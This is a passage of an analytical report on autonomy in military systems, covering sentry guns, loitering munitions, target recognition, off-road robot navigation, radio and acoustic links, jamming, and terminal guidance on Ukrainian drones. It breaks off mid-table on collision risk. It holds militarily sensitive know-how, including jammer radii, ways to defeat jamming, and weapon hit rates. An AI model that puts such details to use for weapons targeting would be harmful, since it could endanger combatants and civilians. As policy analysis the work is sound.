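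The SGR-A1 gun covered only the area around its post, but it could watch that area day and night. South Korea had intended it for the Demilitarized Zone on the border with the North. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, South Korea never deployed it there because the 1953 armistice bars weapons from the zone. The South Korean army instead tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017.

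The SGR-A1 gun reportedly detected possible targets on its own but did not select them in the full sense. It alerted an operator, who took control, warned the person over a loudspeaker and decided whether to fire. Each gun needed at least an operator and a commander.

DODAAM originally designed a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II of 2010, to detect, lock on to and fire at targets by itself. It can supposedly detect and lock on to a person three kilometres away in daylight. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can shoot. DODAAM said that every customer used this mode.

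On land, armies let machines select targets when those targets are incoming rockets or missiles. An active protection system detects a rocket or missile flying at a tank and destroys it just before impact. The oldest in SIPRI's data dates from 1978, and all 17 models were designed to work without human approval. They react too quickly for a person to approve the shot. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from within 10 metres.

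Systems that defend tanks against rockets have little trouble recognising their targets, but many fire explosives close to the vehicle, which may hurt nearby infantry or civilians. The United States had helped pioneer the technology but had not fielded it by 2017, partly because of this danger.

### Recognising vehicles and people

Some weapons could pick out large vehicles and ships before recent advances in machine vision. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile searches a set area for armoured vehicles and can reportedly use detailed radar images to reject buses and cars. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares a ship's infrared image with models that operators build from photographs. Its manufacturer claims that the chance of accidentally hitting a civilian ship is close to zero. Both missiles search for objects with fairly distinctive shapes.

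Machine learning could allow broader target profiles. Instead of specifying each feature by hand, developers train software on many labelled images, and it learns which patterns distinguish a tank from a school bus. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found this kind of target recognition only in experimental research. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a 2021 paper for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Kayser wrote that neural networks and better sensors made a wider variety of profiles possible. By 2025 Russia's V2U drone reportedly used the technology.

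Manufacturers now also advertise weapons that select their own targets. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a small loitering munition that combines a radar seeker with ordinary and infrared cameras, so it can also attack targets that emit no radar signals. IAI says it is capable of "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types". That is a much broader claim than finding radars, and it leaves open how often the weapon would confuse a military truck with a civilian one and what role the operator would have. Kayser found that IAI had described a person approving each strike on video, while also offering a fully autonomous option.

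Bode and Watts (2023), who research autonomous weapons, argue that loitering munitions already set a problematic precedent for human control. The Mini Harpy lends some support to their concern. The same airframe and control station can be used whether an operator approves every target or the weapon selects its own, so an army could stop approving targets without buying a new weapon.

The main technical reason for caution is clutter, meaning objects and background that a sensor can confuse with a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2011 review which found that recognition software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly when the weather worsened or the background became busier. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the review is a poor guide to the error rate of a weapon built in 2026, but its explanation is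 less dated. Software needs training images of targets in all the conditions in which it will be used, and for many targets, especially people, developers struggled to get them. Armed forces often keep the images they have secret. Even a very large collection may not include a particular vehicle half-hidden by smoke and branches behind a burnt-out car.

An enemy can also create the confusion on purpose. A weapon that identifies tanks by their outline and engine heat may select a painted mock-up with a heater inside and miss a real tank under an insulated cover. Decoys fool people too, but a person can notice that a tank has left no tracks or ask another unit to check. An autonomous munition can use such clues only if its developers designed it to. These errors matter less when software only highlights possible targets, as on some of Ukraine's ground robots, because an operator can reject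 a false match before anyone fires.

### What land mines do to the theory

A popular explanation for this history is that machines select targets first where there are few civilians. Kayser writes that targeting autonomy began mainly at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are simpler. UNIDIR reports that experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea, which is relatively "uncluttered".

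In 2005 the US Army took a land version of the Phalanx naval gun to Iraq to protect bases against rockets and mortar shells. The land version engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the naval gun can now also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason for this difference is the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. The Army also chose ammunition that destroys itself in the air, so that live rounds don't fall on people below.

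But land mines are a large exception, as Kayser acknowledges. A typical anti-personnel mine has a pressure fuse and no target recognition, so it can explode under a soldier, a farmer or a child. Armies have laid such mines in fields, on paths and around villages in many countries, spreading them through the domain with the most civilians. Mines belong with the other weapons here because no person approves the particular victim, although they don't "select" targets in the ordinary sense of the word.

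Naval mines weaken the theory further. The combatants of the Second World War laid between 600,000 and a million of them, according to the magazine Seapower. More than 12,000 mines dropped by American aircraft in Japanese shipping routes and harbour approaches sank 650 ships. The United States mined those waters because they carried so much traffic. UNIDIR points out that the strategically important parts of the sea are often crowded, even if most of it is empty.

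The theory is more convincing if it covers only weapons that recognise their targets. Even then, the number of civilians nearby explains less than the type of target and the time available to decide. Tank defences fire automatically even among infantry because rockets are easy to recognise and arrive too fast for a person to respond. Sentry guns watch places with few civilians, but their buyers still wanted a person to approve each shot.

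Mistakes do less harm where there are few civilians, but an armed force can also accept that harm, as many did with land mines before treaties restricted them. Better target recognition can make an automatic weapon safer for bystanders. A drifting contact mine may sink any ship that touches it, whereas the CAPTOR mine's software was designed to let surface ships pass.

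## How physical surroundings make navigation easy or hard

Many weapons that select their own targets stay where people put them or fly through open sky. A vehicle that has to cross the ground by itself has much more to work out, and a common explanation for the slow progress of self-driving ground robots is the ground itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the standard argument, which runs roughly like this:

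1. To navigate without an operator, a machine needs a model of its surroundings, either an explicit map or general rules about how the place works, such as the rules of the road.
2. The less predictable the surroundings, the harder it is for engineers to build a model that covers everything the machine will meet.
3. The air and the underwater world generally contain few obstacles, and engineers understand their physics well enough to describe it in equations.
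4. Land contains many kinds of obstacle, its terrain varies greatly, and the people and vehicles on it are hard to predict.
5. A ground robot therefore needs better perception than an aircraft or a submarine to be equally independent.

UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, an introduction for diplomats, attributes the limited use of ground robots to similar causes, as well as to mud, dust, rain and a reliance on satellite positioning.

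A ground vehicle has to avoid obstacles such as trees, walls and trucks, and it also needs ground that will hold it up. Air supports an aircraft along its whole route, so the aircraft's software mostly has to find empty space and stay in it. A ground robot could still sink into a bog when the space ahead is empty, and it can drive straight through some things that fill the space, such as tall grass.

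### Judging the ground ahead

Rocks, roots, ruts, slopes, dirt and vegetation affect where an off-road vehicle can go and how it responds to steering and throttle (*AlphaTruck*, 2026). GPS and communications are often unreliable off-road, so the vehicle has to carry all its sensors and computing. *AlphaTruck* describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives off-road with only onboard sensors and computing at 6 to 10 metres a second, or about 22 to 36 kilometres an hour.

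A typical system uses a laser scanner, or lidar, to measure the distance to many points around the vehicle, and cameras to add colour and texture. Software merges the readings into a local map and gives each patch of ground a higher score the more dangerous it looks. A planner finds the route with the lowest total score, the vehicle drives the first part of it, and the process repeats.

The hard part is judging how easily a vehicle can cross each patch of ground. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) reviews the main methods, all of which have gaps. Software can judge a patch by its shape, but then tall grass may get about the same rating as rocks. It can judge by appearance, but people must first label a lot of training data, and the labels may not fit new terrain. It can also learn from how the vehicle shook and slipped.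 If the wheels turn fast enough for two metres a second but the vehicle moves at one, it has half the traction it should have. This is the most direct evidence about mud, but it exists only for ground the vehicle has already driven over, so a robot that learned in a dry desert would have little relevant data for a wet Ukrainian autumn.

Speed matters too. Jia and colleagues' software predicts how bumpy each patch will be and picks a speed to suit. Driving faster saves time but shakes the vehicle more, so the software looks for the speed *v* that minimises

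*a*/*v* + *c* × *b*³ × *v*

where *b* is the predicted bumpiness, and *a* and *c* set how much time and shaking matter. The best speed is the square root of *a*/(*c* × *b*³). If the ground is twice as bumpy, the vehicle should slow to about a third of its previous speed.

Driving faster sometimes makes ground passable. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes a test in which a ditch and a tall metal fence stood between a vehicle and its goal. A conventional planner took a long detour around both. The paper's own planner takes speed into account and can choose to jump a ditch. When it was set up for a slow vehicle, it avoided the ditch because the vehicle couldn't go fast enough to clear the gap. A fixed map of "safe" and "unsafe" ground would therefore be wrong for some vehicles.

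People also make navigation on land harder. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that vision software could recognise that a person was walking but not why. On a street the reason is often easy to guess, because most people keep to pavements and crossings. Near a front line, a soldier may sprint across the route, crawl through the grass or lie wounded in a wheel rut.

### Why ditches are hard to see

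Engineers call ditches, holes and drops "negative obstacles". Picture a sensor 1.5 metres above flat ground and a ditch one metre wide, with its near edge 20 metres away. The near edge hides most of the ditch, so the sensor can see only the top of the far wall. By similar triangles, the visible strip is

1.5 × 1 / 20 = 0.075 metres

or 7.5 centimetres tall. The far wall is 21 metres away, so the strip covers an angle of 0.075/21 radians, or about 0.2 degrees. A wall one metre high at 20 metres covers about 2.9 degrees, which is 14 times as much. The strip also looks the same whether the ditch is 10 centimetres deep or three metres deep.

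From 40 metres away, the wall covers half the angle it did at 20 metres, but the ditch covers only about a quarter. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a vehicle that doubles its speed must spot obstacles from about four times as far away. At four times the distance, the wall covers a quarter of its original angle and the ditch about a sixteenth.

Mounting the sensor higher helps a robot detect a ditch, since doubling the sensor's height roughly doubles the angle the ditch takes up in its view. But a taller robot is easier to find and hit, and RAND lists a low profile among the advantages of ground robots.

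According to *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020), a vehicle moving at any appreciable speed often detects a ditch too late to stop. Even a slow robot has to approach from a good angle to tell a ramp from a fatal drop.

Software can also detect ditches that aren't there. One method treats gaps in the lidar data, where no laser pulse came back from the ground, as possible drops. *STEP* (2023), which reports results from a DARPA contest for underground robots, describes a robot that turned a corner into a new room and detected false drops because the lidar hadn't yet covered the floor. In response, the researchers counted a gap as a drop only after the robot had scanned the area for long enough and from different positions, which reduces false alarms but takes time.

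### Field trials since 2005

In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a 212-kilometre desert race for driverless vehicles between California and Nevada. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in under 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 30 kilometres an hour, according to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018). Stanley used GPS to find its position, radar and lasers to sense what was ahead, and a camera to detect the road. Off-road robots often have no road to follow.

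From 2021, DARPA's RACER program tested driverless vehicles on rougher ground. In March 2023, research teams sent 12 vehicles on more than 55 driverless runs through the Mojave Desert, each about 6 to 18 kilometres long (DARPA, *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test*, 2023). The vehicles reached about 40 kilometres an hour but took 24.6 hours to cover 396 kilometres. Their average of 16 kilometres an hour was roughly half of Stanley's speed 18 years earlier. The courses were too different for a fair comparison, but the gap gives some idea of how much a road helps. DARPA said that rocks, bushes, ditches and trees limited the vehicles' speed.

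A test in Texas later that year is better evidence, because the two teams had never seen the terrain or any sensor data from it, and got no practice before the official runs. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes more than 30 successful runs, by day and by night, through bushes, ditches and creek crossings. The vehicles covered over 240 kilometres with nobody aboard and reached 48 kilometres an hour. The announcement doesn't include how often people had to intervene, which is one of the best measures of navigation autonomy.

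What counts as an intervention also matters, because a robot can fail without hitting anything. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an operator took over when an all-terrain vehicle was about to drive into dangerous terrain or had committed to a route from which it would have to double back.

*Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a 12-ton tracked RACER vehicle had to reach a single waypoint 660 metres away, across three hills, two of them with dense clusters of trees. The vehicle's local map reached only 50 metres. With software that simply headed for the goal beyond the edge of the map, the vehicle drove into the trees, backed out, and then became trapped near a ditch on the next hill. A person had to drive it for 60 metres. The researchers' new software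 used camera images to find distant openings between the trees. With it, the vehicle needed no help, but it drove 1,435 metres instead of 942 and took 289 seconds instead of 247. The researchers ran each version only once, so this was more a demonstration than a test.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that by the end of the program, the software could work without GPS or pre-mapped routes. Developers could also retrain it for a new environment in a day, while older systems needed weeks. In November 2025, American soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise against other troops. These results are impressive, but DARPA was judging its own program, and the route was not under artillery fire.

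The European Land Robot Trial (ELROB) brought 21 teams to a military training area in Switzerland in June 2026 for five kinds of task. In the "mule" test, under ELROB's rules (2025), a robot could follow a person from one point to another and then shuttle between the two by itself. *ELROB 2026* (2026), by Fraunhofer FKIE, the German institute that organises the event, reports substantial progress. But many systems struggled in woods, particularly in narrow passages or when something moved in front of them, and no system fully met all the requirements.

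The American and European results can both be right. RACER's teams had spent years improving software on well-equipped research vehicles, whereas ELROB included systems already on the market. ELROB's organisers considered the vehicles mature but found the weakness in the complete system of vehicle, software and user interface. Winter conditions need separate tests, and the US Army plans to try supply robots for the Arctic at a camp in Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026).

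Better driving software wouldn't be enough for robots to replace infantry. According to RAND's April 2026 commentary, most ground robots use wheels or tracks, which are cheap, simple and easy to repair, but soldiers can climb, jump and wade through places these robots can't go. Legs are better on rough ground, but UNIDIR notes that legged robots are generally slow, use more power and can carry only smaller weapons.

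RAND also notes that putting enough computing power on a robot makes it more expensive and complex. An army that expects to lose many robots has good reason to keep each one cheap. Doing the computing elsewhere requires a working link, which autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. These problems may help explain why Ukrainian operators still steer most of their robots, even though RACER vehicles were crossing unfamiliar ground by themselves in 2023.

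### Is land hard, or only land without a map?

Robotaxis show that obstacles and unpredictable people, the standard explanation, can't be the whole reason why ground robots are behind. Few places have more of either than a city. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen used city centres as their example of places that were too varied for programmers to model completely, but robotaxis now carry passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel. RAND also mentions Waymo's cars on the streets of London in spring 2026, ahead of a public launch.

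A street is easier to navigate than a field. Its surface can bear a car's weight, its markings are fairly consistent, and traffic laws make other drivers easier to predict. Companies can also map the same streets repeatedly. If the software's confidence is low, a self-driving car can usually slow down or stop without much danger, whereas a military robot that stops under enemy drones may be destroyed.

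The US Army is now trying to bring these advantages to its bases. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a competition with up to $30 million in prizes for companies that can move soldiers and supplies around a base. At Fort Benning in Georgia, people will spend the first few weeks driving approved routes to collect data for the maps. The routes avoid the airfield, ammunition points and tactical compounds, and each vehicle will carry a safety driver before it goes fully driverless. One competitor, Overland AI, grew out of research for RACER and has off-road experience, but it is also starting with a map here.

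Maps can make rough ground easier to navigate as well. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), researchers gave a full-size off-road vehicle a detailed 3D model of the terrain and its obstacles in advance. The vehicle drove itself at 18 kilometres an hour, with a safety driver aboard. Its only sensor was a unit that combined satellite positioning with inertial measurements, so it needed no lidar or camera.

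Human drivers also benefit from knowing the terrain ahead. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) compared autonomous software with an expert driver at three ditches. The software crossed some of them more slowly, largely because there were sharp ridges at the exits and only the expert knew what lay beyond the ridges.

Land is hard to navigate partly because much of it is unmapped, and mapping it once isn't enough where shelling keeps changing it. A 3D model of the ground also doesn't show how soft it is after rain. The enemy can dig a trench across the road or, as UNIDIR warns, trick a vehicle's sensors into detecting obstacles that don't exist.

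Aerial drones might solve part of this problem. A drone directly above a ditch can see all of it, including the part that the near edge hides from a ground robot. Drones already watch many supply routes in Ukraine, so an army could in principle use their images to update a robot's map just before it leaves, though updates during the trip would need a data link.

### Finding position without satellites

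A map is much less useful to a robot that can't determine its position. The vehicle in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* relied on satellite signals and on corrections sent over a data connection, and an enemy could jam both.

Inertial sensors are the usual backup. They measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the movements to estimate how far the vehicle has travelled and in which direction. Small errors add up as well, so the estimate drifts.

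Here a ground robot has an advantage over an aircraft, because counting the turns of its wheels measures distance directly. Defense and Munitions' *Advanced Navigation's inertial-centric intelligence succeeds in the U.S. Army's contested environment* describes a demonstration that combined the two methods. The position was off by only 11.7 metres after 65 kilometres, despite deliberate jamming. This is the manufacturer's account, and mud would probably increase the error, since wheels can spin without moving the vehicle. An error of 12 metres is small enough for finding a village but far too large for using a map to steer around a one-metre ditch, so the robot would still need to detect the ditch with its own sensors.

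Underwater, where GPS doesn't work, the problem lasts much longer. If an uncrewed submarine's estimate of its position drifts by 0.1 percent of the distance travelled, it will be a kilometre off after 1,000 kilometres. That hardly matters in the middle of an ocean, but it could run the submarine aground as it tries to enter a harbour channel 200 metres wide. To correct the error, the submarine could come up for a satellite fix and risk detection, or compare the shape of the seabed with a chart, if someone has surveyed the area accurately.

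Aircraft can also navigate by matching camera images of the ground to a map or by measuring variations in the Earth's magnetic field. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that American programs for uncrewed aircraft, submarines and supply vehicles don't make such methods a purchasing requirement. Some machines may depend on GPS because buyers didn't require an alternative.

### The easy and hard parts of each domain

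The air is easy to navigate at altitude, but a small drone flying between trees has as many obstacles to avoid as a ground robot. Some of them, such as twigs and wires, are too thin to stop a tracked vehicle but could bring down a drone. The drone also has to lift the weight of its sensors and computer. Mud and ditches don't affect it, and in a forest it may be able to climb above the trees if it gets into trouble. Inside a building it can't escape upward, and satellite signals are often too weak to use for navigation.

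On the open sea, a drone boat meets few fixed obstacles, but the surface moves. Waves tilt a small boat's sensors and can hide a floating log behind a crest. Near the coast, the boat may run onto a sandbank that a camera above the water can't detect. Ports have piers, moorings and often barriers against attack. Crossing most of the Black Sea should therefore be much easier than covering the last kilometre into a defended harbour. Deep water has the fewest obstacles, but a submarine that stays there for long gradually loses track of its position.

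On land, navigation is easiest on roads and bases that people have mapped and can maintain. Open desert is harder, and woods and shelled ground are harder still.

Air, sea and land differ most in how much of a mission a vehicle can spend where navigation is easy. A one-way attack drone can fly above obstacles until its final dive, and a submarine can cross an ocean at depth. A robot carrying water to soldiers in a trench has to drive over the broken ground around them. If this is right, self-driving trucks should become common on supply roads far behind the front well before robots can drive themselves to the trenches.

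## How losing the link pushes machines towards autonomy

Soldiers most need self-driving robots over the last few kilometres to a trench, where the ground also makes self-driving hardest. How easily engineers can make a machine autonomous depends mostly on its surroundings. How badly an armed force needs that autonomy depends instead on how much of the mission fails when the operator loses contact, and on whether a better link would fix the problem more cheaply than better software.

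CSIS argued in its 2026 paper on defining autonomy that drones, ground robots and drone boats share a critical weakness, their dependence on a continuous link to a human operator. CSIS did not include uncrewed submarines, which lose that link whenever they dive.

### Sound instead of radio

Sea water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves quickly. Radio and light reach only tens of metres through it, according to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026). *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) explains that extremely low radio frequencies can travel thousands of kilometres, but need enormous antennas and carry only a few bits per minute. A cable between a submarine and a ship carries plenty of data, but the submarine has to stay near the ship.

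That leaves sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, so an operator at that distance waits more than 13 seconds for a reply. In that time a submarine moving at three metres a second travels 40 metres.

Sound also carries very little data, typically 1 to 10 kilobits a second. Ukrainian ground robots sometimes get as little as 10 megabits a second through Starlink, and *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots* describes the resulting video as poor. One second of that video would take about 17 minutes to arrive over a 10-kilobit acoustic link. Low-pitched sound can reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres, but *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) puts its data rate at only tens to hundreds of bits a second. A navy could use it to send a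 submarine a new waypoint or an order to turn back, though an enemy might hear the transmission, but it is too slow for steering the submarine remotely.

### The radio horizon

In air, radio works well until something gets in the way, and eventually the Earth itself does. Most drone and robot links use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives their maximum range over smooth ground as

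distance in km = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

where h1 and h2 are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If an operator and a ground robot each have an antenna two metres high, the range is 4.12 × (1.41 + 1.41), or about 12 kilometres. If the robot is replaced by a drone at 100 metres, the range is 4.12 × (10 + 1.41), or about 47 kilometres.

Hills, buildings and trees reduce both figures. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports a typical signal range of about seven kilometres for one Ukrainian unit's ground robot, and about 30 when a small aircraft carries a transmitter overhead. Both are well below the ranges in the example, but height again multiplies the range by about four.

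The formula also shows how much the need for autonomy varies within the air domain. Two jets flying at 10,000 metres have a radio horizon of more than 800 kilometres, so a pilot directing a collaborative combat aircraft will rarely lose contact with it because of the Earth's curvature. An FPV drone has to descend to hit its target, and at one metre above the ground its horizon from a two-metre antenna is only about 10 kilometres, even with no obstacles in between.

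Jajcay (2025), who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team, describes the effect of losing the link in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Operators sat up to 10 kilometres from the target and often lost the signal as the drone descended. Some would fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope that inertia carried it there, which made it hard to hit anything as small as a doorway.

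A drone boat's antenna is also low, but the open sea has no hills, and a satellite link isn't blocked by the horizon. This has let Ukrainian crews steer boats across much of the Black Sea by remote control.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

A jammer broadcasts on the radio frequencies a drone uses and drowns out incoming signals. The operator can't steer the drone if the jammer blocks the commands. Jamming GPS prevents the drone from determining its position, even if it never needed an operator.

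Different software addresses each loss. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has given some of its Geran drones stored terrain images from Google's maps to navigate by when GPS is jammed. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, citing the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, reports that electronic defences over Kyiv block drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still get through.

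The usual way to handle the loss of the operator's commands is terminal guidance, a kind of homing that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has marked. Software finds the marked object in each new camera image and steers towards it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage in which a drone loses its signal several times, waits for the pilot to confirm a target, and then changes its on-screen message from "Aim" to "Attacking".

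Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, RBC-Ukraine reports, so the pilot can mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. This may fail against larger jammers, because the pilot could lose the link before seeing a target.

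Terminal guidance helps even without jamming. CSIS found delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot. In that time, a truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres. Onboard software can correct the drone's course without that delay.

A person still chooses the target, but the software may partly determine exactly what the drone hits. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot says his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he placed the marker roughly from two or three kilometres away, the system would adjust it to the car. This helps when there is one car on the road, but if two are close together, the software might move the marker to the wrong one.

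### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The most widely repeated figures come from a CSIS paper. Its interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers suggested that guidance raised the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30–50 percent of the time without guidance, according to the same paper, so their gain would be closer to double than fourfold.

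Jajcay's own count gives a rough check. His team, which had no terminal guidance, hit the target on 43 percent of sorties and lost 31 percent to enemy jamming. Of the sorties that escaped jamming, about 62 percent hit. If terminal guidance had kept every jammed drone on course, and those drones had hit as often as the others, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 62 percent, a large improvement but only about one and a half times the original rate.

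The true effect could be larger, since guidance also helps pilots who aim badly or lose the signal behind a building. It might also make some cancelled missions possible. Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or interference. But guidance can't fix a flat battery or a warhead that fails to explode, which happened on about 10 percent of sorties.

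Other evidence is weaker. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches with the TFL-1 all hit, but a system with a true hit rate of 75 percent would hit ten out of ten about 6 percent of the time. Litnarovych (UNITED24 Media, September 2025) quotes the manufacturer's claim that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective. In a Forbes article summarised by Euromaidan Press, developers of similar systems claimed an 80 percent hit rate in March 2025, while front-line commanders reported mixed results. None of these figures comes from a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without guidance. I expect guidance to bring a real benefit, but probably a smaller one for good pilots than these figures imply.

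Ukraine's armed forces evidently think AI guidance is worth paying for. In 2024 they began buying 10,000 drones equipped with it, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that they wanted it on at least half of the drones they would buy in 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes large-scale use on short-range drones since 2025, and since spring 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike supply convoys far behind the front.

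### Repairing the link instead

Armies can also respond to jamming by using a link that is harder to jam. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries video and commands as light. Russia and Ukraine first used such drones in late 2023, and by 2025 the drones could destroy a tank 40 kilometres from the operator, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*.

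Jajcay writes that a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable can't safely circle a target or double back, and that several pilots he spoke to resisted using the technology. A ground robot can use fibre too, but RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough terrain can cut the cable.

Price has become another problem, partly because AI data centres use the same fibre. In May 2026 a Ukrainian soldier wrote on X that a 50-kilometre spool had gone from $300 to "easily $2,500" and that fibre-optic drones had become less common (DroneXL, 2026). The price rise is a useful test of whether need drives autonomy, because if it does, units should be turning to terminal guidance. The head of The Fourth Law told Resilience Media that this was happening, but he has an interest in saying so because his company makes the TFL-1. Units could also buy a different link, since a Starlink terminal had become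 cheaper than a coil of fibre, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*.

Starlink is also vulnerable because its military users don't control it. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), SpaceX restricted some accounts without warning on the night of 14 October 2026, at the White House's request. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones began losing their signal at speeds as low as 110 kilometres an hour and that troops near Huliaipole cancelled some missions. If speed triggered the cut-off, ground robots travelling at 15 kilometres an hour would have kept their connection. Such a restriction could therefore make autonomy more urgent in the air but change little on land.

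Relay drones are a third option, because their height extends the radio horizon. *Experimental Evaluation of Air-to-Ground VHF Band Communication for UAV Relays* (Galkin, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial for the Irish Defence Forces in which a drone at 500 metres carried a receiver while two five-watt transmitters drove around below. The range was much longer than between radios on the ground, though obstacles still weakened the signal. The enemy can also shoot down the relay drone.

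### Ground robots as the hard case

Ground robots are among the machines in the war that most need autonomy, because they have low antennas, travel slowly and follow routes full of obstacles. Beskrestnov calls communications the "most important and most difficult issue" for them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. Yet in March 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had left autonomous ground navigation largely unexplored, and a year later operators still steered most of the robots.

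Russia's experience fits the theory even less well. Losing Starlink suddenly increased its ground robots' need for autonomy, but many got human escorts instead, the commander of Ukraine's Signum battalion unit said in a March 2026 live stream reported by Euromaidan Press. Russia presumably used people because it had no software ready to do the job.

The need for autonomy may now be having an effect on land. In late November 2026, a Ukrainian ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones while the robot drove. A few days later, Katola (2026) reported in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that AI had driven robots along a front-line route for 17 hours. The manufacturer, Tencore,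 calls this a world first, though in an interview published on 11 November it had described an earlier mission as only "maybe" a first.

These missions are few compared with the more than 30,000 that Ukraine counted in November 2026. They also don't show that a robot can finish its job without a link, since the crew in Mukhina's account was apparently still watching. But watching requires less of a link than steering does. A driver going fast needs about 30 video frames a second, while someone checking for drones can tolerate a picture that freezes for a moment. The 3D map also made the driving easier. Ukraine had needed self-driving robots for years, but it didn't find a way to simplify the problem until 2026.

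### Ease against need

The four domains can be placed roughly as follows, for navigation only.

| | Lower need: a link usually works | Higher need: the link often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to navigate | Sea surface: open water and satellite links | Undersea: few obstacles, almost no link. Air: open sky, but heavy jamming near targets |
| Harder to navigate | No domain as a whole, though a fibre cable can move a ground robot here | Land near the front: rough ground, low antennas and jamming |

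Air fits least well. A jet flying beside its pilot belongs further to the left, and a small drone in a forest belongs in the bottom row. A land vehicle on a mapped road also moves up a row.

The grid fits the evidence so far. Navigation autonomy is most advanced underwater and on long-range attack drones, where it is easy and necessary. Drone boats could probably do more on their own, but satellite links have made that less urgent. Ground robots need autonomy badly and are only beginning to get it. With just four domains, though, many other theories would fit equally well. Changes within a domain are better evidence, and they suggest that need leads quickly to autonomy only when the software is nearly ready and no cheaper link is available.

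Losing the link puts much less pressure on machines to select their own targets than to steer themselves. Steering takes continuous video, whereas approving a target may take one picture and a short reply. Even a 10-kilobit-per-second acoustic link could carry a 100-kilobyte photograph in 80 seconds, which might be fast enough for a ship at anchor. The link would be useless against a target that appears for five seconds, or where jamming blocks every message. But even without a usable link, an army may refuse to let machines make the decision. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian officials oppose letting ground robots decide whom to attack because civilians still live in the contested areas.

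## Collision risk and the rules for avoiding it

A machine that can steer itself may still have to stay out of service because it might hit someone. Collision risk is the likelihood of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose an aerial drone that hit an airliner would kill 200 people, and a drone boat that hit a yacht would kill one. The aerial drone's collisions would have to be 200 times rarer for the two machines to be equally risky.

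In the air, the main worry is hitting an airliner. At sea, a small drone boat would do little damage to a container ship but could sink a fishing boat. Underwater there are few people to hit until a vessel surfaces. In 2001 a crewed American submarine, USS *Greeneville*, surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, killing nine people aboard. Away from public roads, a ground robot is most likely to hit soldiers from its own unit, who load it, walk beside it and may sleep near its route.

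### How much time there is to react

The time available is the distance at which a machine notices the danger, divided by the closing speed.

| Encounter | Closing speed | Distance when noticed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
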